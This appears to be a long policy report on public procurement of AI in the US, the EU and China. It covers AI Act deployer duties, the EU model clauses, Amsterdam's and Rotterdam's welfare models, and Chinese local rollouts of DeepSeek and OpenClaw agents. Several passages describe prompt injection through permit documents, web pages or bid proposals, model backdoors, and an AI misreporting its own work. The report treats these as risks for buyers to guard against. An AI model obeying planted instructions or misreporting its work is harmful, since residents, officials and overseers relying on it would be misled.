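There is no well-documented case of a US state or city ending a contract because an AI system broke a safety term. Some may have done so quietly, since agencies rarely publicize bad purchases and vendors prefer to settle. But few contracts contain such terms, so cases would likely be rare anyway. Michigan's benefits agency, for example, couldn't have held the maker of its fraud detector to a maximum error rate if their contract didn't set one.

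Cities have ended contracts for related reasons. The closest cases are the cancellations of Flock's cameras over unauthorised access, but those concerned who could search the images, not whether the AI worked as promised. New York City's chatbot for business owners is a clearer example of a missing contract term. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found it telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city left it running with a warning to users. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, calling it unusable and citing its cost.

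Regulators have sometimes stepped in when contracts did not protect buyers. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and had misled the hospitals. He relied on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, which suggests that a false attestation to a public buyer could have consequences even if the contract says little about AI.

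The other example comes from schools, many of which bought AI weapons scanners from Evolv. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had exaggerated how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects, and that they had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The contracts generally tied schools in for several years. Under its settlement with the FTC, Evolv had to let some of them cancel, which their contracts had not allowed.

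## How do European cities and regions buy AI under the AI Act?

A European city has some protection whatever its contract contains, because the AI Act puts duties on both the provider and the deployer. By contrast, the schools that bought Evolv's scanners needed a federal regulator to get them out of their contracts. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and many used in policing, schools and hiring. Most of these duties do not apply until December 2027, and none sets a maximum error rate. A city that wants a firm standard or earlier protection still has to write it into the tender.

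### What the Act asks of a city

Suppose a Dutch city buys a model that flags welfare applications for investigation. *Article 26*, in the Commission's online copy of the Act at the AI Act Service Desk, sets out the city's duties as deployer. The city must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with real authority to oversee the model, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the model endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national supervisor.

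The duty to suspend is valuable because the city doesn't first have to show that the vendor broke the contract. But the article doesn't specify whether the city must keep paying during the suspension, so the contract should cover that.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. According to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the assessment describes how and how often the city will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the city will do if the harm occurs. The city sends the result to the supervisory authority. Article 27 does not require the city to wait for approval, and in similar cases the city may rely on an assessment the provider has already done.

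The assessment would be most useful before the tender. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (2025) gives the example that a city buying facial recognition could use what it learned from the assessment to write accuracy requirements into the tender. But the Act only requires the assessment before deployment, and the city may have signed the contract by then. If the assessment then shows that the city needs error rates for different groups of applicants, the vendor can charge for them or refuse to provide them.

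Under Article 49, public deployers must also register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database. Article 26 forbids them to use a high-risk system that the provider has not registered. This may be the easiest of their duties to enforce, since a purchasing clerk can look up the product in a few minutes.

A city can also take on the provider's much heavier duties by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A welfare office that bought a general assistant to summarise memos and then used it to judge benefit claims would probably become the provider. It would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The original provider must normally help, unless it clearly specified that its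 system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so developers have an incentive to say this in their terms.

The Act lets each member state decide to what extent regulators may fine public bodies. In some countries, a city that skipped a required assessment might not be fined.

### Which duties apply today?

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

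| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Obey the bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Follow the transparency rules, for example by labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Obey the new bans on AI for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 |
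| Carry out the deployer's duties and the rights assessment for listed uses, such as benefits and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Carry out the deployer's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Bring older high-risk systems into line | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

As of early December 2026, only the rules in the first four rows bind a city. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note by the law firm COBALT, stresses that the transparency rules were not delayed. These rules matter most to a city that builds its own chatbot, because the city is then the provider and must make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

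The date for registration is less clear. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration requirement, Article 49, is in the fifth. The rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are in the first section, though, so a city probably has nothing to register until they apply. The ban on using unregistered systems is also postponed.

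Under the rule in the last row, a city that puts a welfare model into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design won't have to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030. A city that waits until December 2027 will have to meet them 32 months earlier. Some cities may therefore hurry to buy before the deadline.

Older laws still apply in the meantime. The EU's data protection regulation requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data and restricts fully automated decisions. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that municipalities could request to detect welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

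### From Amsterdam's terms to the EU's clauses

Amsterdam began imposing duties on AI suppliers by contract before the Commission proposed the AI Act. NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* dates the work from late 2019, though other accounts put the terms in 2018. The city worked with lawyers, buyers, suppliers and developers on the terms, which separated the information a city needs from the information a company wants to keep secret.

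Suppliers had to explain the system's purpose, how it was developed and what data it used. They also had to give the city enough information to tell a resident which factors led to a decision and what would have changed it. They had to reveal source code only in an audit or when the city could not explain a decision without it. Under these terms, the vendor behind Idaho's secret benefits formula could have kept its code from the public, but residents would still have learned why they got the amount they did.

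Jeroen Naves, a Dutch lawyer, then worked with two Commission departments to turn the terms into common European clauses, according to Living-in.EU's *New Version of AI Clauses available for discussion*. A draft appeared in September 2023. The current text, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), follows the final AI Act closely. Using it is voluntary, and the Commission calls it a working document that does not state its official position.

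| Subject | What the supplier must do | Where the clause is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set in advance | The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data | Use representative data, record where they came from and look for bias | It assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data |
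| Logs | Record events automatically, keep the logs and hand them over when the contract ends | Live access for the city is optional |
| Human oversight | Let staff understand, override and stop the system | The city must still provide staff with time to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach the levels listed in an annex | The annex is blank |
| Cybersecurity | Take the measures listed in another annex | The annex names types of attack but no measures |
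| Audit | Open its records, premises and staff to the city's auditor once a year and after any substantial modification | The city pays its own auditor, and also owes the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds a breach |

The audit right is the strongest part. The city may hire an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix the faults found in the audit within a reasonable period is automatically in default, and it can't suspend its duties because of a dispute over audit fees. Few of the American contracts that Kim and Kesari studied seem to have an audit right this strong. The cybersecurity annex is also better than Everett's clause because it mentions "inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake", which would cover an email with hidden instructions.

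The data clause suits a company that trains its own model on a city's welfare records. But a small vendor whose product runs on another developer's language model has never seen the training data, so it can't promise that they are representative.

The blank accuracy annex is the most serious problem. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he argues that buyers without much expertise will fill the gaps with whatever standard exists or whatever the vendor offers, and that buyers who can write their own requirements hardly need the clauses. He wants a library of worked-out options for each annex and an independent authority that would license public purchases of AI.

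He is probably right about the annexes, but he underestimates how useful the rest is to an ordinary city. A town with one lawyer could not easily draft an audit right this thorough. The clauses also take effect when the supplier delivers the system, so a city that signs in early 2027 gets most of the Act's protections by contract many months before the law requires them. For a system already in use, the gap could be more than three years.

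Under the clauses, delivery happens when the supplier tells the city that the system meets the agreed conditions, so the supplier in effect assesses its own work. Naves (2023), in *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that his draft did not cover acceptance, payment or liability and had to be attached to a contract that did. A city that wants an acceptance test must therefore add one to the contract.

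A "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment, which the supplier carries out itself. The definition excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its first assessment, so a supplier that listed "periodic replacement of the underlying model" there could argue that swapping one model for another requires no new assessment. None of the clauses deals directly with an AI that misreports its own work, although the logs and oversight measures would help reveal it.

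A permit assistant would usually not be high-risk, so a city would start from the light version of the clauses. Sanchez-Graells found that the 2023 light version had no default terms for audits or corrective action, and expected it to govern most purchases.

There is little evidence of how often public buyers use Amsterdam's terms or the EU clauses. NGI reported that several Dutch municipalities, regional governments and agencies were adopting Amsterdam's terms, but did not name or count them. There seems to be no published count of tenders that attach the EU clauses, and no public example of a city using them to penalise a supplier.

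### What may a European tender demand?

A city that fills in the blank annexes must also obey EU procurement law. Directive 2014/24 covers most local purchases of goods and services worth more than about €216,000. It requires buyers to treat bidders equally and to set requirements that are proportionate and linked to the subject matter of the contract (what the city is buying).

In 2012 the Court of Justice of the EU applied an earlier version of these rules to the Dutch province of North Holland, which wanted coffee machines that served organic and fair-trade coffee. The Court accepted that the province could favour fair-trade coffee, even though fair trade doesn't change how the coffee tastes. But it ruled against the province for relying on particular private labels instead of listing the underlying criteria, and for requiring suppliers to show that they were socially responsible businesses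 in general.

A city buying a benefits agent can therefore require it to pass a test with hidden instructions, as long as any vendor's product may take the test. The city could probably also ask how the developer trained and tested the model inside the agent. Requiring the developer to publish a safety framework for all its models would look like regulating general company policy, which the directive's recitals say is not linked to the subject matter of the contract. A US state would face a similar problem with the same clause but would have a better chance of defending it.

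European buyers must also be able to verify the claims they award marks for, a duty that American buyers mostly lack. In 2003 the Court considered an Austrian tender that gave 45% of the marks to suppliers of renewable electricity. It allowed the criterion in principle, but held that a buyer may not award marks for claims it cannot verify. The 2014 directive now requires buyers to be able to check what bidders say. A losing bidder could therefore challenge a tender that gave points for answers like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The rule should push cities towards running their own tests, or towards the easier option of leaving safety out of the scoring.

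The law is less settled on whether a city may demand more than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) explains that the Act's rules for providers are fully harmonised, so a region could not pass a law that banned high-risk systems from its market for failing an extra regional test. But the rights assessment for public deployers is a minimum. Gill-Pedro argues that a public authority may investigate more deeply, or decline to use AI at all, and that a provider can't use EU law to challenge the decision.

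His argument concerns the decision to deploy. Extending it to contract terms seems reasonable, because a vendor that refuses a city's terms can still sell the product to everybody else. But a case about surgical stitches suggests some caution. A public hospital in Crete rejected stitches as unsafe although they carried the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. In 2007 the Court held that the hospital could not simply reject them on safety grounds if they met the tender's requirements, and had to use the official procedure for challenging the mark.

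High-risk AI systems will also carry the CE mark. A city would be unwise to accept bids for any marked system and then reject the winner as generally unsafe. It would do better to state in the tender how well the system must perform on the city's own cases, since the mark doesn't show how a model trained elsewhere will treat applicants in Amsterdam, for example. No court has yet decided how the EU Court of Justice's ruling on CE-marked surgical stitches (Medipac, C-6/05) applies to AI.

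The EU is also rewriting its procurement rules. The Urban Agenda for the EU's *Key insights from the Public Procurement Partnership Meeting* (2026) reports that city officials discussed a proposed regulation in Haarlem in May. Like the AI Act, the regulation would apply directly, whereas each country has had to turn the current 2014 directives into national law. Such a recent proposal would normally take more than a year to pass, so cities should plan on the 2014 rules for now.

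### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's best-known attempt to meet a high standard was Smart Check, a model it developed largely itself. It was meant to pick out the welfare applications that deserved a closer look, which caseworkers did by judgement. The city trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier applications. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which could stand in for them.

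The city's first tests found that the model was biased anyway. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality and people from non-Western backgrounds more often than others. The team reweighted the training data to correct this, and the gap almost disappeared on the old cases.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model for three months on about 1,600 real applications, with caseworkers judging the same applications independently. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people to investigation than the caseworkers did, and was little better at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned it that November, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

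The pilot suggests that acceptance tests using only old cases, such as Bellevue's trial on past permit applications, can miss faults. Smart Check would probably have passed a fairness test of that kind. A test on old claims would still have caught the faults in Michigan's fraud detector, but subtler faults may show up only on new applicants. A contract could provide for both tests, with staff still making the decisions during the test on new applicants so that a bad model harms nobody.

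Amsterdam found the bias because it could compare results by nationality and background. Many cities avoid using such data for fear of breaking privacy law. The Digital Omnibus now gives deployers a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its example is tools that score applications for public permits.

Reporters from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the project with the city's cooperation, and much of what the public knows about Smart Check comes from their work. Amsterdam had spent years on the model, had consulted experts and welfare recipients, and could inspect every part of it. A city that buys a closed product would start out knowing far less about how it works.

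### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a much less thoroughly tested model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by their supposed risk of breaking the welfare rules, and it called in some of those with high scores for investigation. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 inputs, 21 times as many as Smart Check. They included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of how people presented themselves.

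The city's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. Lighthouse Reports then obtained the model and its training data, so its reporters could run tests that are impossible with documents alone. They invented welfare recipients, changed one characteristic at a time and compared the scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch each tended to raise a person's score.

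The model was not very effective either. The city estimated that it was about 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found a problem in 10 of every 100 households, checking 100 households chosen by the model would find a problem in about 15, and the other 85 would have been investigated needlessly.

Any buyer could change one input at a time without seeing the model's internal workings, using a test account and a spreadsheet of invented people, as long as the contract allows it. Rotterdam could therefore have run the experiment in 2017. Outsiders rarely get the chance, since most of the other European agencies that Lighthouse asked refused to release their models.

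### What algorithm registers leave out

Public registers of algorithms are supposed to reveal systems like Rotterdam's to residents. Amsterdam and Helsinki had registers before the Dutch government launched a national one in 2022. The European Commission's *Public Sector Tech Watch* describes work by Eurocities, a network of large cities, on a common format based on the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers. The registers show residents what a system is for and whom to ask about it.

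City AI registers mostly don't report how often a system is wrong. An entry may state that a person reviews every result but not how often that person overturns one. Listing a system has also been largely voluntary, so a resident who finds no entry can't tell whether the city has no such system or hasn't listed it. The researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argue more broadly that registers present a system as a settled fact and leave no place to ask whether the city should have it.

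The EU database will fix part of this, because public deployers will have to register their high-risk systems there and include a summary of their rights assessment. But the police will register their systems in a section that the public can't see. A chatbot that gives residents wrong advice about their benefits usually won't be in the database, because it isn't high-risk.

Providers can also decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list is exempt because it poses no significant risk. They must still register it, but the Omnibus deleted the requirement to publish a short summary of their reasons. Supervisors can ask for the provider's full assessment, but residents and rival bidders cannot. A city can require the assessment as a condition of the tender.

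## Which safety rules bind Chinese provinces and cities that deploy AI?

A European city can set conditions for an AI system when it publishes a tender, but many Chinese governments did not need a tender to get their first large language model. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model for free on 20 January 2025, so any district with suitable servers could download the model and run it on its own network. A district that did this had no contract with DeepSeek, so it had to get any promises about safety from the cloud or software firm that installed the model.

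### Seven weeks of DeepSeek

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected R1 to its systems in early February 2025 and made it available to more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025). By 17 February at least eight cities had announced similar projects, as Jiang, Li and Yuan reported in *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025). By early March the number was 72 provincial and city governments, according to Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank whose map is reproduced in Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). Mainland China has 31 provincial-level governments and 333 at the prefecture level just below, so 72 would be about a fifth of them in seven weeks.

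Local governments deployed a variety of AI systems. Beijing offered a round-the-clock adviser to people registering a business. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, put DeepSeek into a chatbot, its 12345 hotline and a system that helps dispatch emergency services. A Guiyang official said the dispatch system could help save lives by recommending first aid.

Hotlines were an obvious place to start deploying AI. Calls to Beijing's line rose from 11 million in 2020 to 76 million in 2022, and 88% of the 2022 calls were simple enquiries, according to the *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

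The performance figures all come from the governments that bought or installed the systems. Guangzhou's city government told Jiang and colleagues that its upgraded hotline had cut average waits by 43% and sent 97% of calls to the right place. The upgrade combined DeepSeek with other new technology, so DeepSeek's share of the improvement is unknown.

Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of task. It claimed that they raised the accuracy of sorting residents' requests from 70% to 95% and corrected document formatting with more than 95% accuracy. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’* describes one of the systems drafting administrative penalties from the notes of case discussions. Formatting is easier to get right than content, and a well-formatted penalty can still cite the wrong rule.

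Futian adopted its own safety rule, which requires each AI employee to have a named human "guardian". A district official told Sixth Tone that the guardian is accountable if anything goes wrong. Guardians therefore have a strong reason to read the AI's drafts, but also a reason to keep quiet about errors that nobody else has noticed. A guardian who didn't choose the model can also do little to improve it.

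### Futian's "Government Lobster"

In early March 2026 Futian replaced its AI employees with a version that can take actions as well as draft text. It runs on a local adaptation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that lets a language model operate programs, files and accounts on a computer. The new version is nicknamed "Government Lobster" after OpenClaw's red lobster logo.

According to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026), when somebody applies to change a health permit, the agent downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes. A manual check could take a full working day. The agent also sorts residents' complaints and looks for their causes, which used to take employees up to a month.

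Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the company Futian hired to build the system, said it runs inside the government's external network (an unclassified network linking official bodies) and relies on existing cloud security. That protects it from intruders but not from prompt injection, because applicants supply the permit documents and could plant instructions in them. China Daily does not name the model behind the new version. If it is still DeepSeek's, the system may be especially vulnerable, because the US government found that agents built on DeepSeek were far more likely to follow planted instructions.

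Xiao also praised the agent's long-term memory and its ability to teach itself. Both make a one-off acceptance test less useful. The retesting clauses that American lawyers discuss apply when a vendor updates the system, but an agent that learns from its work can change after the district tests it, even without an update.

### Which national rules reach a government office?

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures of 2023, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and six other central bodies issued. They cover services offered to the public and exempt companies, research institutes and similar bodies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The exemption does not name government offices but probably applies to them too. The Measures therefore cover a city chatbot that answers residents, but probably not Longgang's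 assistant for civil servants. A hotline where the AI suggests answers to a human operator is a borderline case.

A company whose public service could influence opinion must also file its model before launch. It submits its own safety assessment to the internet regulator of its province, which examines the file and passes it to the national regulator for a decision. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed can use a simpler registration with the provincial regulator. By the end of 2024, the national regulator had accepted 302 filings, and provincial regulators had registered 105 such applications. The provincial regulator is the first to examine a model, but it also answers to provincial leaders who may want local companies to succeed.

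The test for a filing is much more specific than anything in the American contracts that Kim and Kesari counted. China's cybersecurity standards committee set it out in 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed. Under the 2024 text, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 or more. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

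This test has a measure, a pass mark and a guard against over-refusal. But it mainly measures whether the content of answers offends "core socialist values", discriminates, or infringes somebody's rights. It does not check what an agent changes when it handles a benefit record. Developers can also run the test themselves.

Early on, companies could sell large models to governments without filing them. In 2023 CAICT counted at least 56 companies with large models in government use, of which 15 had registered products. The other 41 weren't necessarily breaking the law, since the measures were only months old and many of the products served officials rather than the public.

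*Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) closed part of this gap. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, issued the guidelines in October 2025 with the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. They apply to departments at every level, including their internal work. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, officials should adopt "only market-tested model products and services that have been filed".

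Departments may train their own models on specialist data for specialised work, such as helping law enforcement officers or predicting market risks. The regulators did not repeat the filing condition for these models, which leaves the condition weakest where a mistake could do a person the most harm.

The guidelines also divide AI deployment among levels of government. Provinces may run computing power and models centrally and offer them to the governments below. Prefecture-level cities deploy AI under their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the same models and computing power as the government above them rather than build their own. The regulators wanted to avoid waste and the security risks of fragmentation. They did not recommend a shared model or explain how a province should choose one.

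A county clerk with no expertise benefits considerably from this if the province chooses well. As with American cooperative contracts, however, one attack could work in every county.

On safety the guidelines are fairly thorough. Departments should:

- test the model's outputs, functions, connected data and vulnerabilities before launch, and fix what they find;
- detect and intercept prompt injection;
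- keep logs and audit them regularly;
- label AI output and warn users of its limits;
- check answers to the public, for example by human review or by comparing several models;
- keep the AI in a "supportive" role.

The last item is the closest the text comes to an alignment requirement, because it limits the authority an AI may have. The document also encourages departments to explore agents, but leaves them to work out how an agent that files, sorts and sends things can stay in a supporting role.

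The guidelines set no pass mark, deadline or penalty, and the regulators describe them as a "basic reference". They carry more weight than that phrase suggests, because the central government can inspect and discipline local officials, but a vendor could not be in breach of them. The rules with real penalties are older and more general. Officials who put state secrets into an unclassified chatbot can face prosecution, and the cybersecurity law requires operators to secure their networks according to a national grading scheme.

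### Standards still on the way

Technical standards could supply the missing numbers. The Internet Society of China's *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), a set of requirements for government language models, took effect in August 2025. It is an association standard, so buyers can choose whether to adopt it. In January 2026 the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee released a draft guide to the secure use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), for comment. Alibaba's cloud company and Huawei were among the drafters.

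Agents have prompted further drafting. On 3 April 2026, about four weeks after Futian's launch, the authorities ordered work on *人工智能 政务智能体系统技术要求* (2026), technical requirements for agent systems in government. The letter Z in its plan number marks it as non-binding technical guidance.

The Standardization Administration of China (2026) has ordered a mandatory standard on the basic safety of agent applications. Mandatory standards have legal force in China, so the finished standard would apply to an agent in a district office even if the tender didn't mention it. For now, there is no binding standard specifically for agents.

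### What three Shanghai tenders require

Tenders show which of these rules local buyers turn into conditions. Three Shanghai tenders from 2026 are fairly detailed, but one rich city is weak evidence about poorer provinces.

Minhang, a Shanghai district, invited bids in February for a platform on which its departments could run models and build agents, at a maximum price of 18.47 million yuan, or about $2.7 million (Minhang big data centre, *闵行区大模型应用能力支撑平台建设项目*, 2026). Putuo, another district, was buying a similar platform the same month (Putuo urban operations centre, *普陀区政务大模型综合管理服务平台建设项目（软件）更正文件*, 2026). Shanghai's 12345 hotline also requested data analysis and AI services. It provided AI help at 4 operators' seats in 2024 and 80 in 2025, and planned to do so at 400 in 2026.

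| Requirement | Minhang platform | Putuo platform | Shanghai hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed model | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |
| Domestic technology | Chinese AI chips, or the bid fails | A domestic IT environment | Not requested |
| Security certification | No certificate for the finished platform | Level 3 protection, plus outside security and cryptography tests | Level 3 protection for the existing platform |
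| Content safety | A filter with more than 40 categories | A detector for sensitive words | Accurate answers that comply with the rules |
| Evaluation of behaviour | A tool that asks attack questions, with no pass mark | A tool that measures accuracy, with no pass mark | Indicators that the bidder proposes |

Level 3 is the middle grade of the national cybersecurity scheme, and accredited assessors must test Level 3 systems every year. Like GovRAMP, it covers little of the model's behaviour.

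Minhang's firmest technical condition is that each of five servers must carry at least eight Chinese-made AI chips, and a bid that falls short is invalid. Shanghai's development and reform research institute also prioritized domestic technology, requiring it even for a research assistant with a small budget of about 2 million yuan. Minhang's rule does not cover what a model is built on, though. The district awards points for compatibility with five models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama, which the American company Meta developed.

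The scoring gives safety very little weight. Twelve items that Minhang marks as important carry 24 of the 100 points, for things such as the size and power consumption of servers, warranties and staff certificates. The bidder's plan for the safety module is worth one point, while a bidder can earn five points by showing five earlier AI contracts.

The module's filter sorts prompts into categories, and the district can let an answer through, substitute a stock reply or block it. Five of the eight top-level categories that Minhang lists are political, and two of those concern Xi Jinping, China's leader. The filter also supplies prepared answers on subjects such as territorial disputes. A separate tool generates ordinary and attack questions from the national standard's categories and charts how often a model fails.

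The Minhang tender therefore requires the vendor to deliver a way of testing models but sets no score that a model must reach. The attack questions test whether a model can be tricked into giving a forbidden answer. Minhang's departments will also use the platform to build agents that run code and call other systems, and the worry there is that an attack could make an agent take a forbidden action. A district could add a test for such attacks at little cost, since the vendor is already building the testing tool.

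Putuo has the better acceptance procedure. The vendor must pass software, security and cryptography tests by outside bodies, then complete a trial run of at least two months. If the platform fails final acceptance, the trial starts again. By then the district will have paid 80% of the price, so it can withhold only the remaining 20%. Putuo insists on domestic IT in the tender, yet it also asks for one software product to come with SOC 2 reports, a form of security audit designed by the American accounting profession.

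Minhang spreads its payments more cautiously and withholds about 30% until the end. But under its contract template, if the district fails to carry out acceptance in time, the vendor may do it alone and send in a report, and the system counts as accepted.

The hotline even requires bidders to propose the indicators themselves, including indicators for defences against attacks on the model. One service it is buying helps judge whether a department was at fault when it sent a complaint back, and another detects callers who make threats. The request sets no maximum error rate for either. The hotline should have set a limit itself, because a caller wrongly marked as threatening could suffer for it.

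None of the three buyers asked for a filing number, perhaps because the best-known Chinese models all come from companies that have filed. But a filing covers only what the company submitted, so a district that downloads DeepSeek's weights and trains them further on its own documents has a model the regulator has never examined.

The Beijing Lawyers Association offers an easy improvement in its voluntary guide, *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025), which draws on the city justice bureau's experience of building a legal model. The guide's sample contract has blanks for the name and filing number of the underlying model. The association also recommends that vendors check regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and reassess safety after every major update. The backdoor check is the weakest of these measures because no test reliably finds a well-hidden trigger, but a record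 of what the vendor tried would still be useful.

### The finance ministry's part

China's finance ministry sets the rules for government purchasing, so it could put a safety condition into every local tender. Its 2023 purchasing standards for computers, servers, operating systems and databases do something similar by steering party and government bodies towards processors and operating systems that have passed a state security evaluation.

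There is no sign of an equivalent for AI models. The finance ministry's recent notices concern price and origin. Its notice on abnormally low bids (2026) told buyers to hold IT suppliers to standards on openness and compatibility, and forbade hidden charges. Since January 2026 buyers have also had to apply a national definition of a domestic product. *关于贯彻落实《国务院办公厅关于在政府采购中实施本国产品标准及相关政策的通知》的意见*, which instructs finance departments, protects foreign-owned firms whose goods meet that definition. Chinese buyers therefore have detailed rules on the origin of servers, but none on how often the AI models running on them may be wrong.

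### Subsidies and warnings

Local governments also pay companies to build AI for them. Shenzhen's fund for 2025 offered up to 5 million yuan for a product that a government body had put into real use. The city's data bureau said in the *2025年深圳市政务人工智能开放场景应用专项资金申请指南* (2025) that it would judge products on usefulness, novelty and how easily others could copy them. Assessors may consider safety test reports, but the guide does not require one. Fujian's industry department (2026) invited applications that could include agents, and asked for products that were technically advanced, reliable and already in use with clear results.

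The AI agent OpenClaw set off another round of local government support in March 2026. Longgang announced "Lobster service zones" where people could get the agent installed for free, and a high-tech district in Wuxi, near Shanghai, drafted a plan to offer up to 5 million yuan in support, according to China Daily.

In February China's industry ministry had warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to attacks and data leaks. In March the national computer emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on a web page could cause OpenClaw to reveal a user's keys, that it could delete important data by mistake, and that some of its plug-ins were malicious. Both warnings concerned settings and precautions, so a city could heed them and still pay the subsidy. Shenzhen could have linked its subsidy to the warnings by paying only for agents that had resisted hidden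 instructions in a test.

The central government, like the cities, wants rapid adoption of AI. In February 2026 it required the wide use of AI in public bidding by the end of the year, including to inspect tender documents, help evaluate bids and spot collusion (Zhu, *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding*, 2026). Officials will therefore soon be using AI to help them choose software, and a bidder would have much to gain from hiding an instruction for the AI in its proposal.

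### Haste and correction

Local officials in China depend on the level of government above them for their careers. The economists Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster, although later researchers gave more weight to political connections. Either way, an official gains from a visible success that superiors have asked for, but not from avoiding an error that would never have come to light. In February 2025, for example, the party secretary of Zhengzhou called on all the city's officials to master models like DeepSeek.

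The regulators seem to share this diagnosis. In their guidelines they warned departments against blind pursuit of technological leadership, redundant construction and "forced or ineffective usage", probably because some departments had already made these mistakes.

The opposing view is that the central government can risk some haste because it can correct mistakes quickly. This view has some merit. Beijing can reach every county with one document, while the US Congress has failed for two years to agree on what states may do. The central government is also used to letting local governments experiment before it regulates, as in the pilot zones. The national warnings about OpenClaw came within weeks of it becoming popular.

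Regulation of government models has moved more slowly. The guidelines came eight months after Longgang's launch. Four months later, the Shanghai districts of Minhang and Putuo were each buying a platform with its own document-writing assistant. Shanghai's districts rank with prefectures in the official hierarchy but count as county-level in national statistics, so it is debatable whether the advice against separate systems applied to them. Futian is plainly below the prefecture level, but it could argue that an agent is not a model and that the regulators had encouraged agents.

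There is no public case of the central government ordering a city to withdraw a language model because it was unsafe. How quickly the central government responds depends on hearing about failures, and it hears about them mostly from the officials who would be blamed. Thome found no widespread reports of failures by March 2025, but that was early, and nearly all the information came from the governments concerned.

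Correction probably works best for faults that an inspector can see from outside, such as duplicate platforms, unfiled models or secrets on the wrong network. A benefits assistant that misstates a rule in one case out of fifty is much harder to detect. The shared platform that the guidelines call for each province to build could help, because it monitors the models running on it. If the province read a random sample of the platform's logs, it would not have to wait for counties to report their own mistakes.

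## What can sandboxes and pilot zones require of AI companies?

Governments often discover faults in AI they have bought only after staff have begun to rely on it. A government that hosts a trial can find them earlier, because the company needs its permission to start. In a regulatory sandbox or pilot zone, a company gets something it otherwise couldn't have, such as relief from a rule or access to streets, patients or data. In return, the authority sets conditions, monitors the trial and can stop it.

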